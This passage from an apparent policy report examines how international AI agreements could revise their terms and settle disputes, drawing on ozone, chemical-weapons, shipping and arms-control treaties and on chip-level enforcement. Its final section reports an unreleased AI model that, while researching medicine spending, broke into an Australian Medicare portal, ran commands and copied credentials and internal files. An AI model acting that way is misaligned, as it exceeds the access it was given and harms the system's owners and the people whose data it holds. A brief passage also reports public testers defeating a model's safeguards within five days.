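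The order did have the advantage of speed. If the bypass was as serious as officials feared, a procedure with hearings and expert panels might have left it open for weeks. A fixed list of dangerous capabilities might not have helped, because the reported problem was a failed safeguard. An if-then clause could have covered that failure by requiring the developer to restrict a model when an independent tester confirmed a bypass. The developer would have had to restore access once the tester confirmed the repair, and Anthropic would have known what it had to fix.

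Some opponents of heavy AI regulation want a written threshold for the same reason. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that a clear threshold would make it harder for a president to shut down a model because he dislikes the company or what the model writes. It cites Anthropic's draft law, which defines catastrophic risk as materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The institute also wants the government to defend any shutdown before a judge.

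The numbers in Anthropic's draft are clear, but before a release officials could only predict deaths from tests. The argument would therefore shift from how much harm is too much to how likely the harm is. The two governments would have the same argument over the virology clause, though they could at least agree beforehand on who makes the prediction and what evidence that body must publish.

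## Revising the terms without negotiating a new treaty

The body that makes those predictions will sometimes find that the threshold itself is wrong, and the governments will then have to change it. In other fields, governments have often written specific terms at the start and agreed on a quick way to change them. In the invented cost example, this approach cost less than an open-ended standard as long as each revision came no more than about three months late.

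Drafters also have to decide what happens if the parties can't agree on a change. The old number can stay in force, a new one can take effect anyway, or the whole agreement can lapse. This choice can matter more than the size of the majority required to approve a change, because it determines which side gains from delay.

### Phasing out CFCs

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Developed countries had to halve their 1986 consumption by 1998, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, a history by the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

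The parties to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) tightened its CFC limits through a procedure called adjustment. Article 2 lets them change the size and timing of the cuts for any substance the protocol already controls. They must receive the proposal at least six months before they meet. If they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as that group includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, normally six months after official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it.

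An adjustment can be very small. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows that in 1995 the parties tightened a cap on HCFCs, which many companies used in place of CFCs, by replacing "Three point one" with "Two point eight".

To control a new substance, the parties to the Montreal Protocol need a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. They adopted an adjustment and an amendment on the same day in London in 1990. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records that the adjustment came into force in March 1991. The amendment did not come into force until August 1992, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

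| Change | Adopted | In force | Months | Ratification needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 adjustment | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 8 | No |
| 1990 amendment | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | 25 | Yes |
| 1992 adjustment | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 10 | No |
| 1995 adjustments | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 8 | No |

An AI agreement could divide its terms in the same way. The parties might lower a compute threshold by adjustment, but they would need an amendment to start counting the computation a model does while people use it, unless the drafters had made that adjustable too.

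The Montreal procedure would still be slow for AI. Parties get six months' notice before the meeting, and a change takes effect at least six months after it, so the process takes a year or more. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. An AI agreement could have much shorter waiting periods, because a developer could probably start reporting smaller training runs within weeks, whereas chemical companies needed time to rebuild factories.

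The voting rule's importance is also easy to overstate. The parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how an outvoted government would have behaved. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and industry was finding substitutes for the chemicals being phased out. A developer that has to stop training its best model has no obvious substitute.

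### Novichok and the chemical lists

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general ban with specific lists. The ban covers any toxic chemical unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and in a quantity that suits that purpose. It therefore applies to poisons that nobody has invented yet. The lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals states must declare and which inspectors routinely check.

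Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok nerve agents by the 1980s, and one of them, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in the early 1990s. The agents were still not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists in March 2018, when attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. The attack broke the convention's general ban, but inspectors had no routine way of looking for Novichok because it wasn't listed.

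Any party can propose a change to the lists. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and then its Executive Council of 41 states has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change binds everyone 180 days after official notice. These periods add up to 420 days, about 14 months. A single objection sends the proposal to a conference of all the parties, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.

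The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals in October 2018, and Russia followed with a list of its own. The conference approved additions from both proposals in November 2019 by an explicit decision rather than by a lack of objections. The changes took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal, and were the first to the lists since the convention came into force in 1997.

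Governments' decision not to use the procedure caused more of the delay than the procedure itself. They had known about Novichok for more than two decades, but some were reluctant to publish chemical structures that might help others make it. Governments could face the same problem with AI if attackers could learn what to look for from a public list of dangerous abilities.

An AI agreement could still combine a general ban with a shorter list of specific dangers. The ban would apply to releasing any model that gives serious help with mass killing, even if nobody had listed the danger, and evaluators would use the list to decide what to test every time. If the list were out of date, releasing a dangerous model would still be illegal, but evaluators might not discover the danger until someone had used the model.

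### Silence as consent in shipping

Since the 1970s, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has treated its members' silence as acceptance of treaty amendments. Before then, members had to explicitly accept each change to the main convention on safety at sea, and several sets of amendments never came into force because too few governments got round to accepting them.

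Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt a change to a technical annex. The change is then accepted unless a third of the parties, or parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object within a set period, usually ten months. It comes into force six months after acceptance. A party that objects in time doesn't have to follow the change.

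Revising terms without a new treaty works for routine rules, though slowly. In spring 2026 the parties agreed on new pollution limits for ships in the North-East Atlantic. inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026) reported that the measure comes into force in September 2027 and that the limits apply a year later.

Counting silence as acceptance doesn't help when members are unwilling to adopt a change. In April 2025, IMO members approved a draft of the Net-Zero Framework, which would tighten fuel standards and put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, but that October they adjourned the final vote. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) describes how a group led by the United States pushed for delay and the Trump administration threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the plan.

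By spring 2026, 59 countries supported the draft as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. If only those 110 countries voted, adoption would need 74 votes. Five more days of talks in November failed, and the draft now cannot be adopted before 2027, as PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reported. The rules would come into force 16 months after adoption, more than three years after members approved the draft.

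Opponents might still be able to assemble the tonnage to block a change after its adoption. The United States counted Liberia and Panama among its partners, according to *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026). Both countries register a large share of the world's ships.

If changing a compute threshold decides whether OpenAI or DeepSeek may train its next model, governments will probably fight over it as they have over the price on emissions, even though the threshold looks like a technical matter, like a sulphur limit.

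### An amendment stuck since 2013

The London Protocol of 1996 restricts dumping at sea. In 2008 its parties made a non-binding agreement not to allow ocean fertilisation except for legitimate research. Ocean fertilisation means adding iron or other nutrients to seawater so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) describes a 2013 amendment that would make this approach legally binding. The amendment covers ocean fertilisation now, and the parties could later add other kinds of marine geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the sea to counter climate change).

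The amendment is not yet in force. Two-thirds of the parties must accept it first, and it will then bind only those that have accepted it, under the rule set out in the University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol*. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* lists nine acceptances as of 2025. The protocol has more than fifty parties, so the amendment needs well over thirty acceptances. At a rate of nine acceptances every twelve years, it would come into force in about 2060.

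Meanwhile, companies have begun projects at sea. In 2025 the parties noted the growing number of such activities and made a plan to increase ratifications, according to IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*. They also continued work on guidance for other techniques, such as sinking plant matter and making seawater more alkaline. Governments can apply the non-binding decisions in the meantime, but they can also ignore them without breaking the treaty.

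The London Protocol has a fast procedure for amending its annexes, under which changes bind every party that doesn't object within 100 days. In November 2006 the parties amended an annex to allow carbon dioxide to be stored under the seabed, and the change was in force by February 2007. In 2009 they adopted an amendment to the main text to allow carbon dioxide to be exported for such storage. The Dutch government's *Amendment to Article 6 of the 1996 Protocol* shows that countries were still ratifying it in December 2025 and gives no date for its entry into force.

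So where the drafters put a provision made a difference of at least sixteen years. The 2013 amendment would also create an annex that the parties could extend quickly, but they can't use it until the amendment completes the slow procedure for changing the main text. If AI negotiators want a quick revision procedure, they should put it in the original treaty.

In 2019 the parties partly got around the delay over carbon dioxide exports by agreeing that willing countries could apply the amendment provisionally. Two governments could do the same with a new AI test while the others decide whether to ratify it.

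### The European Union's layers

The European Union has spread its rules for frontier models across texts that it can change at different speeds. The AI Act contains the main duties, and changing it takes new legislation. The original Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024.

The Commission can change the Act's 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, a decision that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have authorised it to take. It first consults national experts. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. If neither objects, the new figure becomes law.

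A code of practice details how developers can show that they comply. Independent experts began drafting it in September 2024 with nearly a thousand participants. They missed the May 2025 deadline and finished in July, about three weeks before the duties began. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused and must show compliance in other ways.

The Commission moved fastest with non-binding guidelines. In April 2025 it suggested treating models trained with more than 10²² operations as general-purpose, and by July it had raised the figure to 10²³. But the guidelines didn't change the more important 10²⁵ threshold, even though dozens of models had already passed it, which shows that officials might not use a legal power to revise a number quickly.

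| Revision procedure | Who proposes | Who decides | Whom it binds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | Any party | Parties by consensus; failing that, two-thirds, with majorities of developing and other countries | Every party | 8 to 10 months after adoption, plus 6 months' notice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, lists | Any party | Executive Council, or the full conference if a party objects | Every party | About 14 months without objection; 20 months for Novichok |
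| MARPOL, technical annexes | Any party | Two-thirds of those voting, unless enough parties object afterwards | Every party that doesn't object | At least 16 months after adoption |
| London Protocol, main text | Any party | Two-thirds of those voting, then acceptance by two-thirds of the parties | Only parties that accept | More than 12 years so far for the 2013 amendment |
| EU AI Act, compute threshold | European Commission | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Developers that sell in the EU | 3 to 6 months after the Commission's decision |

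The proposals for AI treaties call for more frequent revision than most of these procedures allow. Scholefield and colleagues cite Miotti and Wasil, who want the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold, and Heim and Koessler, who would revise it every couple of months. The parties to a treaty could manage an annual review, but revising the threshold that often would almost certainly require a standing body with powers like the Commission's. The Commission answers to a parliament and courts that have no global equivalent.

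### A framework convention with some duties already in it

A framework convention, the design Singapore has proposed for AI, also leaves room for later rules. Villalobos and Maas argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that rivals can join such a convention more easily because it starts with vague duties and leaves the details to later protocols. It might also prevent the United States and its allies from making one AI treaty while China leads other countries into another.

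But the protocols can take a decade or more. The Kyoto Protocol came into force eleven years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. The two main protocols to the biodiversity convention took ten and twenty-one years. The ozone treaties were the exception, since governments agreed the Montreal Protocol less than three years after its parent convention. Villalobos and Maas also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that governments usually choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked. If so, they can expect the protocols to be difficult to negotiate too.

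Villalobos and Maas therefore favour a hybrid agreement. It would have a broad scope, but would include detailed duties and a way to verify them from the first day where governments already agree. They suggest it might ban highly advanced systems that people could misuse very easily or that might pursue their own goals. It would also list the protocols governments must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines.

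The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is an example of a hybrid. It regulated shipments in detail but left liability to a later protocol. The shipment rules worked as law, but the liability protocol, adopted in 1999, had still not come into force 25 years later. A drafter should therefore put whatever matters most in the first text. A deadline for a protocol helps only if missing it has consequences. For example, the treaty could contain a simple compute limit that applies automatically until the parties agree on something better.

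Governments may not agree on as much as the hybrid requires. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions that support "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but a country can vote for those resolutions and still oppose a ban on any particular model. Duties that already have broad support, such as reporting serious incidents, would be a more realistic starting point.

### Rules inside the chips

Revisions could take effect much faster through computer hardware than through a treaty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. This processor could confirm that a developer had used less than a set amount of compute without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, for instance by pausing a large training run until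 the model had been tested.

To change the rules, an agreed group of countries would sign a software update. Each chip's extra processor might have to install an update every three months or stop the chip from working, so a new compute limit could reach every chip in the scheme within that time. A government that lost the vote could not quietly delay compliance, but it could leave the scheme by making chips without the extra processor. This would take time, and the other countries might notice.

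Petrie and colleagues used a simple model to estimate that countries would keep the agreement if a defector had at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, racing carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning was no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. In a rough calculation where keeping the agreement is worth 1 and losing or causing a catastrophe is worth 0, defecting at those limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so a country would be almost indifferent. If it valued winning three times as much as keeping the agreement, it would defect.

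No such system exists yet. Petrie and colleagues expected that secure versions might take years to develop, and they acknowledged that a global scheme for controlling computers could be badly abused. The chips also could not detect whether someone looking for a software flaw intended to repair or exploit it.

If the countries disagree about an update to the rules and sign nothing, every chip might stop working, which would give enormous power to any country whose signature the others needed. The designers could instead let the old rules continue, but then any country that preferred them could keep them by refusing to sign.

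### Agreements that expire

A treaty with an end date gives its parties a chance to renegotiate all its terms when it expires. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) that states limit a treaty's duration as insurance. She predicted that states are more likely to choose a fixed term when they are more uncertain about the treaty's future benefits and when they are more averse to risk. They are less likely to choose one when renegotiation is burdensome. Her tests on a random sample of agreements supported these predictions.

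A treaty can run for a fixed term and then be extended, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was. West Germany, Italy and some other countries without nuclear weapons did not want to renounce such weapons permanently before they knew how the treaty would affect them. The parties agreed to an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 the conference extended it indefinitely. Governments negotiating over AI face at least as much uncertainty. A short term also lowers the stakes of their negotiation, as Fearon's bargaining model implies.

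An end date can also terminate an agreement that the parties still need. New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two countries used the extension, then let the treaty expire in 2026 without a replacement.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements and found none that set out in advance what would have to happen before its limits ended. The agreements mostly covered early withdrawal, often by letting a state leave if it cited "extraordinary events" and gave notice.

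He recommends a five-year agreement that limits training compute from the start. During that time the parties would set up a new body to propose conditions for relaxing the limit, but the parties themselves would have to agree to them. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. Unlike the usual framework convention, this agreement would begin with the restriction and leave the details of how to lift it for later.

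A good condition for relaxing a limit is hard to write. One candidate is that paid testers fail to make a capable model produce harmful answers. Finke describes one such trial, in which nobody got the system to fail in all ten test cases after about 3,000 hours of testing. When the system's makers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty body that relied on the first result would have relaxed the limit too early.

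Finke would also let a country withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so a party would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. Four months is shorter than the notice period in roughly 70 per cent of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied. It might also be too short for the other parties to adapt if the United States or China left.

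The plan is weakest when the parties disagree. A government that wants the limit gone could let it expire by rejecting every proposal for five years and then refusing an extension. Developers that expected this could spend the fifth year buying chips. If the limit instead continued until everyone agreed to relax it, any one government could keep it in place, perhaps long after the danger had passed.

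A fixed compute limit would also loosen as training methods improved. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after five years a developer could stay under a limit of 10²⁴ operations and still train a model that would have needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the start.

### Loosening, outvoting and capture

Any procedure that makes a limit easy to tighten may also make it easy to loosen. The original Montreal text, reproduced in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), let the parties cancel the 50 per cent cut by a two-thirds vote if those voting for cancellation also accounted for two-thirds of consumption. They never did so, but they kept a power to exempt essential uses after the phase-out, which allowed companies to go on making CFCs for asthma inhalers.

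Drafters could require a larger majority to loosen a limit than to tighten it, but governments might then insist on a weak limit at the start, knowing it would be hard to loosen later. It's also not always obvious which changes loosen a rule. If the pass mark on the virology test were fixed at 60 per cent, a panel that replaced the questions with harder ones would let more capable models through without changing the mark. If the mark were the average virologist's score on the same questions, harder questions would matter much less.

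Governments also dislike being outvoted. Oil-producing countries have demanded that the shipping framework be based on consensus. According to the Dutch government, Costa Rica told the other MARPOL parties in November 2025 that substantive changes would take effect in Costa Rica only after it had completed its own constitutional procedures.

An agreement can give the countries with the most at stake more control over changes to its terms. The Montreal Protocol at first required the majority for an adjustment to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled substances, which favoured the large industrial countries. The parties replaced this rule with separate majorities of developing and other countries, according to UNEP's text of the 1990 amendment. If an AI agreement counted votes by computing power, as MARPOL counts objections by shipping tonnage, the United States could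 probably block any change alone.

The United States and China would probably each demand a veto over changes. A quick procedure would still be useful, because once both governments agreed on a new figure, neither would have to wait for ratification. Letting them opt out of changes they disliked would be worse than giving them a veto, since an agreement on frontier models loses most of its value if either country stops following its limits.

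Specialist bodies can make better technical decisions than diplomats, but the people who understand frontier models best often work for the companies that build them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained that large developers had better access to the drafting of the EU's code than other groups did. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting the conditions for relaxing a limit, whatever those conditions were meant to achieve. He also warns of pressure from people who want to keep the limit even if AI development becomes safe.

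Under both the Montreal Protocol and Finke's plan, experts assess the evidence or propose conditions, and governments decide. This limits what a captured panel can do, but it slows decisions and lets governments ignore good advice. An AI agreement could let its expert panel change test questions and small technical settings itself, and leave changes to the deployment threshold to the parties. The panel would have to publish its reasons and its members' financial ties to developers.

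Even if the parties revise a rule quickly and honestly, the revision normally applies only to later releases. If a developer released a model in February and the parties tightened the threshold in March, they could still disagree about whether the February release broke the old rule.

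## Leaving hard cases to dispute procedures

If two governments disagree about whether the February release broke the old rule, either one gives way or somebody else decides. Treaties usually set out a series of procedures for such disputes. The governments first consult each other, then take the matter to a joint commission with members from both sides. If that fails, independent experts may establish the facts. The last step is a binding ruling, either by arbitrators whom the parties choose for a single case or by the judges of a standing court.

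| Step | Who decides | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The governments themselves | A named contact and a deadline for answering |
| Joint commission | The governments, through permanent delegations | Private meetings and room for compromise |
| Expert fact-finding | Independent specialists, on facts only | Access to the model, its logs and the staff who ran it |
| Arbitration | Judges for one case | Consent in advance, and someone to appoint judges if a party won't |
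| Court | Standing judges | Consent in advance, and governments that keep filling the seats |

No international court can hear a case against a state that hasn't consented. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so they would have to consent in the AI treaty itself. Even that may not be enough. China joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provides for arbitration, but took no part in the case the Philippines brought in 2013 over the South China Sea, and rejected the 2016 ruling.

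India and Pakistan have used most of these procedures under their 1960 treaty on the Indus rivers. Routine questions go to a joint commission, technical differences to a neutral expert, and other disputes to a court of arbitration. In January 2005 Pakistan asked for an expert to review India's Baglihar dam, and a Swiss engineer ruled in February 2007, after considering how dam design had advanced since 1960. In 2016 the two governments disagreed about two other dams. Pakistan wanted the court and India wanted an expert, and the argument over who should decide held up both procedures for six years. An AI agreement with several procedures therefore needs a rule about who chooses between them.

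The judges or experts also need evidence, which the two sides lacked when they argued over the 150-kiloton limit, and any remedy has to come early enough to help.

### What "distribution" means

The best argument for leaving hard cases to a tribunal is that it can examine the technology in dispute, which drafters have to imagine in advance. If a treaty required testing before "deployment", its drafters wouldn't need to list every way of using a model. A tribunal could decide later whether running an unreleased agent on the open internet counts. This argument assumes that the tribunal is well informed, and the same assumption underlies the results in trade models that support giving a tribunal wide powers.

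Courts have applied old treaty terms to new activities. In 2009, the International Court of Justice decided that an 1858 treaty allowing Costa Rica to use the San Juan river for commerce also covered boats carrying tourists.

A WTO case between the United States and China, known as DS363, raised the same question about newer technology. When China joined the WTO in December 2001, it promised to open several service industries to foreign companies, including "sound recording distribution services". It later barred foreign investors from distributing music online. China argued that its promise covered only physical products such as CDs, while the United States argued that it covered recorded music in any form.

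The WTO Appellate Body agreed with the United States. In its report, *China* (2009), it called China's terms "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time" and pointed out that WTO commitments last indefinitely. If words kept the meaning they had at signing, two countries with identical commitments could have different duties just because they joined in different years.

China also argued that a tribunal should interpret an ambiguous promise in the way that least burdens the state that made it. The judges found that this principle didn't apply because they were looking for the common intention of all the members, not China's alone. Under the same approach, a government couldn't escape a duty to test before deployment by saying it never had AI agents in mind.

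But DS363 is weaker support for deferral than it first appears, because the judges didn't have to apply an old promise to a technology that nobody had foreseen. *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009) quotes the pre-appeal panel's finding that the electronic distribution of music was already a "commercial reality, albeit limited" by 1998, so China's negotiators could have excluded it. The Appellate Body also doubted that using the words' 2001 meanings would have changed the result.

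The question was also easy for lawyers, who could use dictionaries and the rest of the treaty to decide whether selling a download is a kind of distribution. They would need laboratory tests to decide whether a developer's testing was adequate.

### Thirty-three months

The WTO dispute DS363 took almost three years. According to the US Trade Representative's case history, *Measures Affecting Trading Rights and Distribution Services for Certain Publications*, the United States requested consultations on 10 April 2007. The WTO didn't appoint the panel's members until 27 March 2008, almost a year later. The panel then missed its six-month deadline because of scheduling difficulties and reported in August 2009. WTO members adopted the final ruling on 19 January 2010, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO Adopts Appellate Body Report on US-China Film Distribution Dispute* (2010).

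The case took just over 33 months from complaint to adopted ruling. *Trading Cultures* describes it as complex and broad-based, since it also concerned books, films and DVDs, so it was probably slower than most. The WTO's timetable allows about 15 months for a case with an appeal.

If capability, measured by task length as before, doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(15/4), or about 13, during a 15-month case and by a factor of about 320 during the 33 months of DS363.

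Whether a delay in ruling matters depends on what the judges have to decide. A ruling that "deployment" includes a company's internal use of a model would apply just as well to a model 13 times as capable. But by the time judges ruled that a weekend of testing was inadequate, the developer would probably have replaced the model that was tested.

A government that loses a WTO case must change its rules, but it normally owes nothing for the harm they caused in the meantime. China and the United States agreed to give China another 14 months to comply, until March 2011. A government could therefore break WTO rules for almost four years without legal penalty. An AI developer that gained a four-year lead in this way would have little reason to fear losing the case.

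### An appeal court without judges

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body needs three of its seven members to hear an appeal. The United States began blocking new appointments in 2017, and when two members' terms ended in December 2019, only one member remained. American officials under presidents of both parties had complained that the judges created obligations governments had never agreed to and that appeals took too long.

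A WTO ruling normally takes effect when the members adopt it, which they do automatically unless they all object. But they can't adopt a panel's report during an appeal. There are no judges to hear appeals, so a losing government can block the ruling by filing one.

In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada and others agreed on the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement as a substitute for the missing Appellate Body. They settle appeals among themselves through an arbitration clause already in the WTO's rules. According to *WTO Appellate Body Reports and other appellate decisions*, the members do not adopt awards under that clause, so the lack of an Appellate Body can't delay the awards. But the United States hasn't joined, so the arrangement wouldn't help in a case like DS363.

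Writing vague duties now and letting judges fill them in later has a serious problem, which is that the tribunal may disappear. If it does, a precise limit on training compute is still clear, but a duty of "adequate" testing goes back to meaning whatever each government says. Flexible interpretation may also make the tribunal less likely to survive, because the losing side can complain that the judges invented the duty. An AI treaty could at least name an outside official to fill any seat that stays empty for, say, 60 days.

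### "Other physical principles"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty left a question about future technology for later and set up no court to answer it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against long-range missiles, partly because a country that felt protected might be more willing to strike first. Each could defend two sites, later reduced to one, according to a note in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. They also agreed not to develop, test or deploy ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The treaty described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

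The negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace interceptors. In a side text called Agreed Statement D, they said that if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, specific limits on them would have to be discussed in a joint commission and agreed by amendment. They did not say clearly what either side could do in the meantime.

This became important after President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 to research missile defences, including lasers in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such systems.

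The legal dispute was largely about the word "currently" and the purpose of Statement D. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the treaty's definition covered only the kinds of hardware that existed in 1972. If it had already covered lasers, he reasoned, the negotiators would not have needed Statement D. Under this broad reading, the two countries could develop and test lasers in space and had to discuss limits only on deploying them.

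Defenders of the narrow reading replied that "currently" introduced an example, so the ban on space-based systems included lasers. Statement D still had a purpose, because the treaty let each side develop and test fixed land-based systems, and the statement made clear that neither could deploy a new kind until both had agreed on limits. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected the broad reading.

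WTO judges could rule on much the same question about music, but the ABM Treaty had only a Standing Consultative Commission, in which either government could block any conclusion. American politics did more than the commission to limit the broad reading. The Reagan administration said its programme would keep to the narrow reading for the time being. Senator Sam Nunn argued that the Senate had approved the treaty on the narrow reading, and from 1987 Congress withheld money for tests that the narrow reading prohibited. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

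The commission did deal with smaller problems. In 1977 the United States shrank the shelters it had put over some missile silos after Soviet officials complained that they blocked the view of satellites. The commission did much worse with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American intelligence found in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, but the Soviet government insisted that this one tracked satellites. It didn't admit the breach until 1989, when its relations with Washington had improved.

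The two sides also had to separate banned defences from permitted defences against shorter-range missiles, a distinction the treaty did not define. They began talks in 1993 and signed agreements in September 1997, 25 years after the treaty. The agreements allowed interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second if no test target flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or had a range above 3,500 kilometres. The limits on targets also applied to faster interceptors, but each government was to judge for itself whether the treaty allowed those.

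The 1997 agreements also banned space-based interceptors for use against shorter-range missiles, along with space-based devices on other physical principles that could replace them. The agreements never came into force. Russia ratified them in 2000, but President Clinton never sent them to the Senate, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002.

Better drafting might not have saved the ABM Treaty. By 2001 the United States wanted a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned under either reading. The treaty also lasted 30 years, longer than it might have if negotiators had held out for a precise limit on lasers in 1972.

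The gap in Statement D would still be easy to avoid. Suppose an AI treaty limited large training runs and left models "built by other methods" to later discussion. A government whose developers had found such a method would say it was permitted until the talks ended, while its rivals would say it was banned. The drafters could instead count any new method towards the existing limits until the parties agree otherwise. The government with the new method would then have a reason to start and finish the talks.

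### The agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. During training and testing, OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. It was supposed to use published statistics. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which summarises the company's statement, the model ran commands on the portal, wrote files to it, and copied internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

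Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on emails and messages that the Australian government released in November. The hearing date comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Breach (early on 19 June in Australia) | 18 June | 0 |
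| OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | By 12 August | 55 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 84 |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | 85 |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September | 89 |
| Prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 93 |
| Parliamentary hearing | 6 October | 110 |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". His officials had rated the incident "low" in impact, and took nine more days to tell his office.

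Suppose an agreement had obliged the United States to make its developers report such a breach within 72 hours of finding it, to an office that always has someone on duty. Australia would have heard by about 15 August, 26 days earlier. Most of the nine-day delay inside the Australian government would probably have disappeared too. (The US-China incident channel could use a similar deadline, once the two governments decide what counts as an incident.)

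Better monitoring might have shortened the first 55 days, when nobody knew about the breach, but a reporting deadline would not have. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the October hearing that the company now monitored models in real time during training. That had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

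The binding steps of the ladder would have changed little, because the two sides barely disagreed. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had used government websites without authorisation and apologised for its response. A tribunal would also have had no clear reporting duty to enforce. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify anyone.

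Independent fact-finding might have been more useful. OpenAI said in its September email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its later statement listed credentials among what the model retrieved. The company may have learned more in between, or the two texts may refer to different credentials. Australia had little way of checking. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

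The same article reports that OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised chips, at more than $500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents. An international commission couldn't repeat a search of that size. It would have to sample the records and rely on the developer to have kept the rest, so a duty to preserve records has to exist before any incident.

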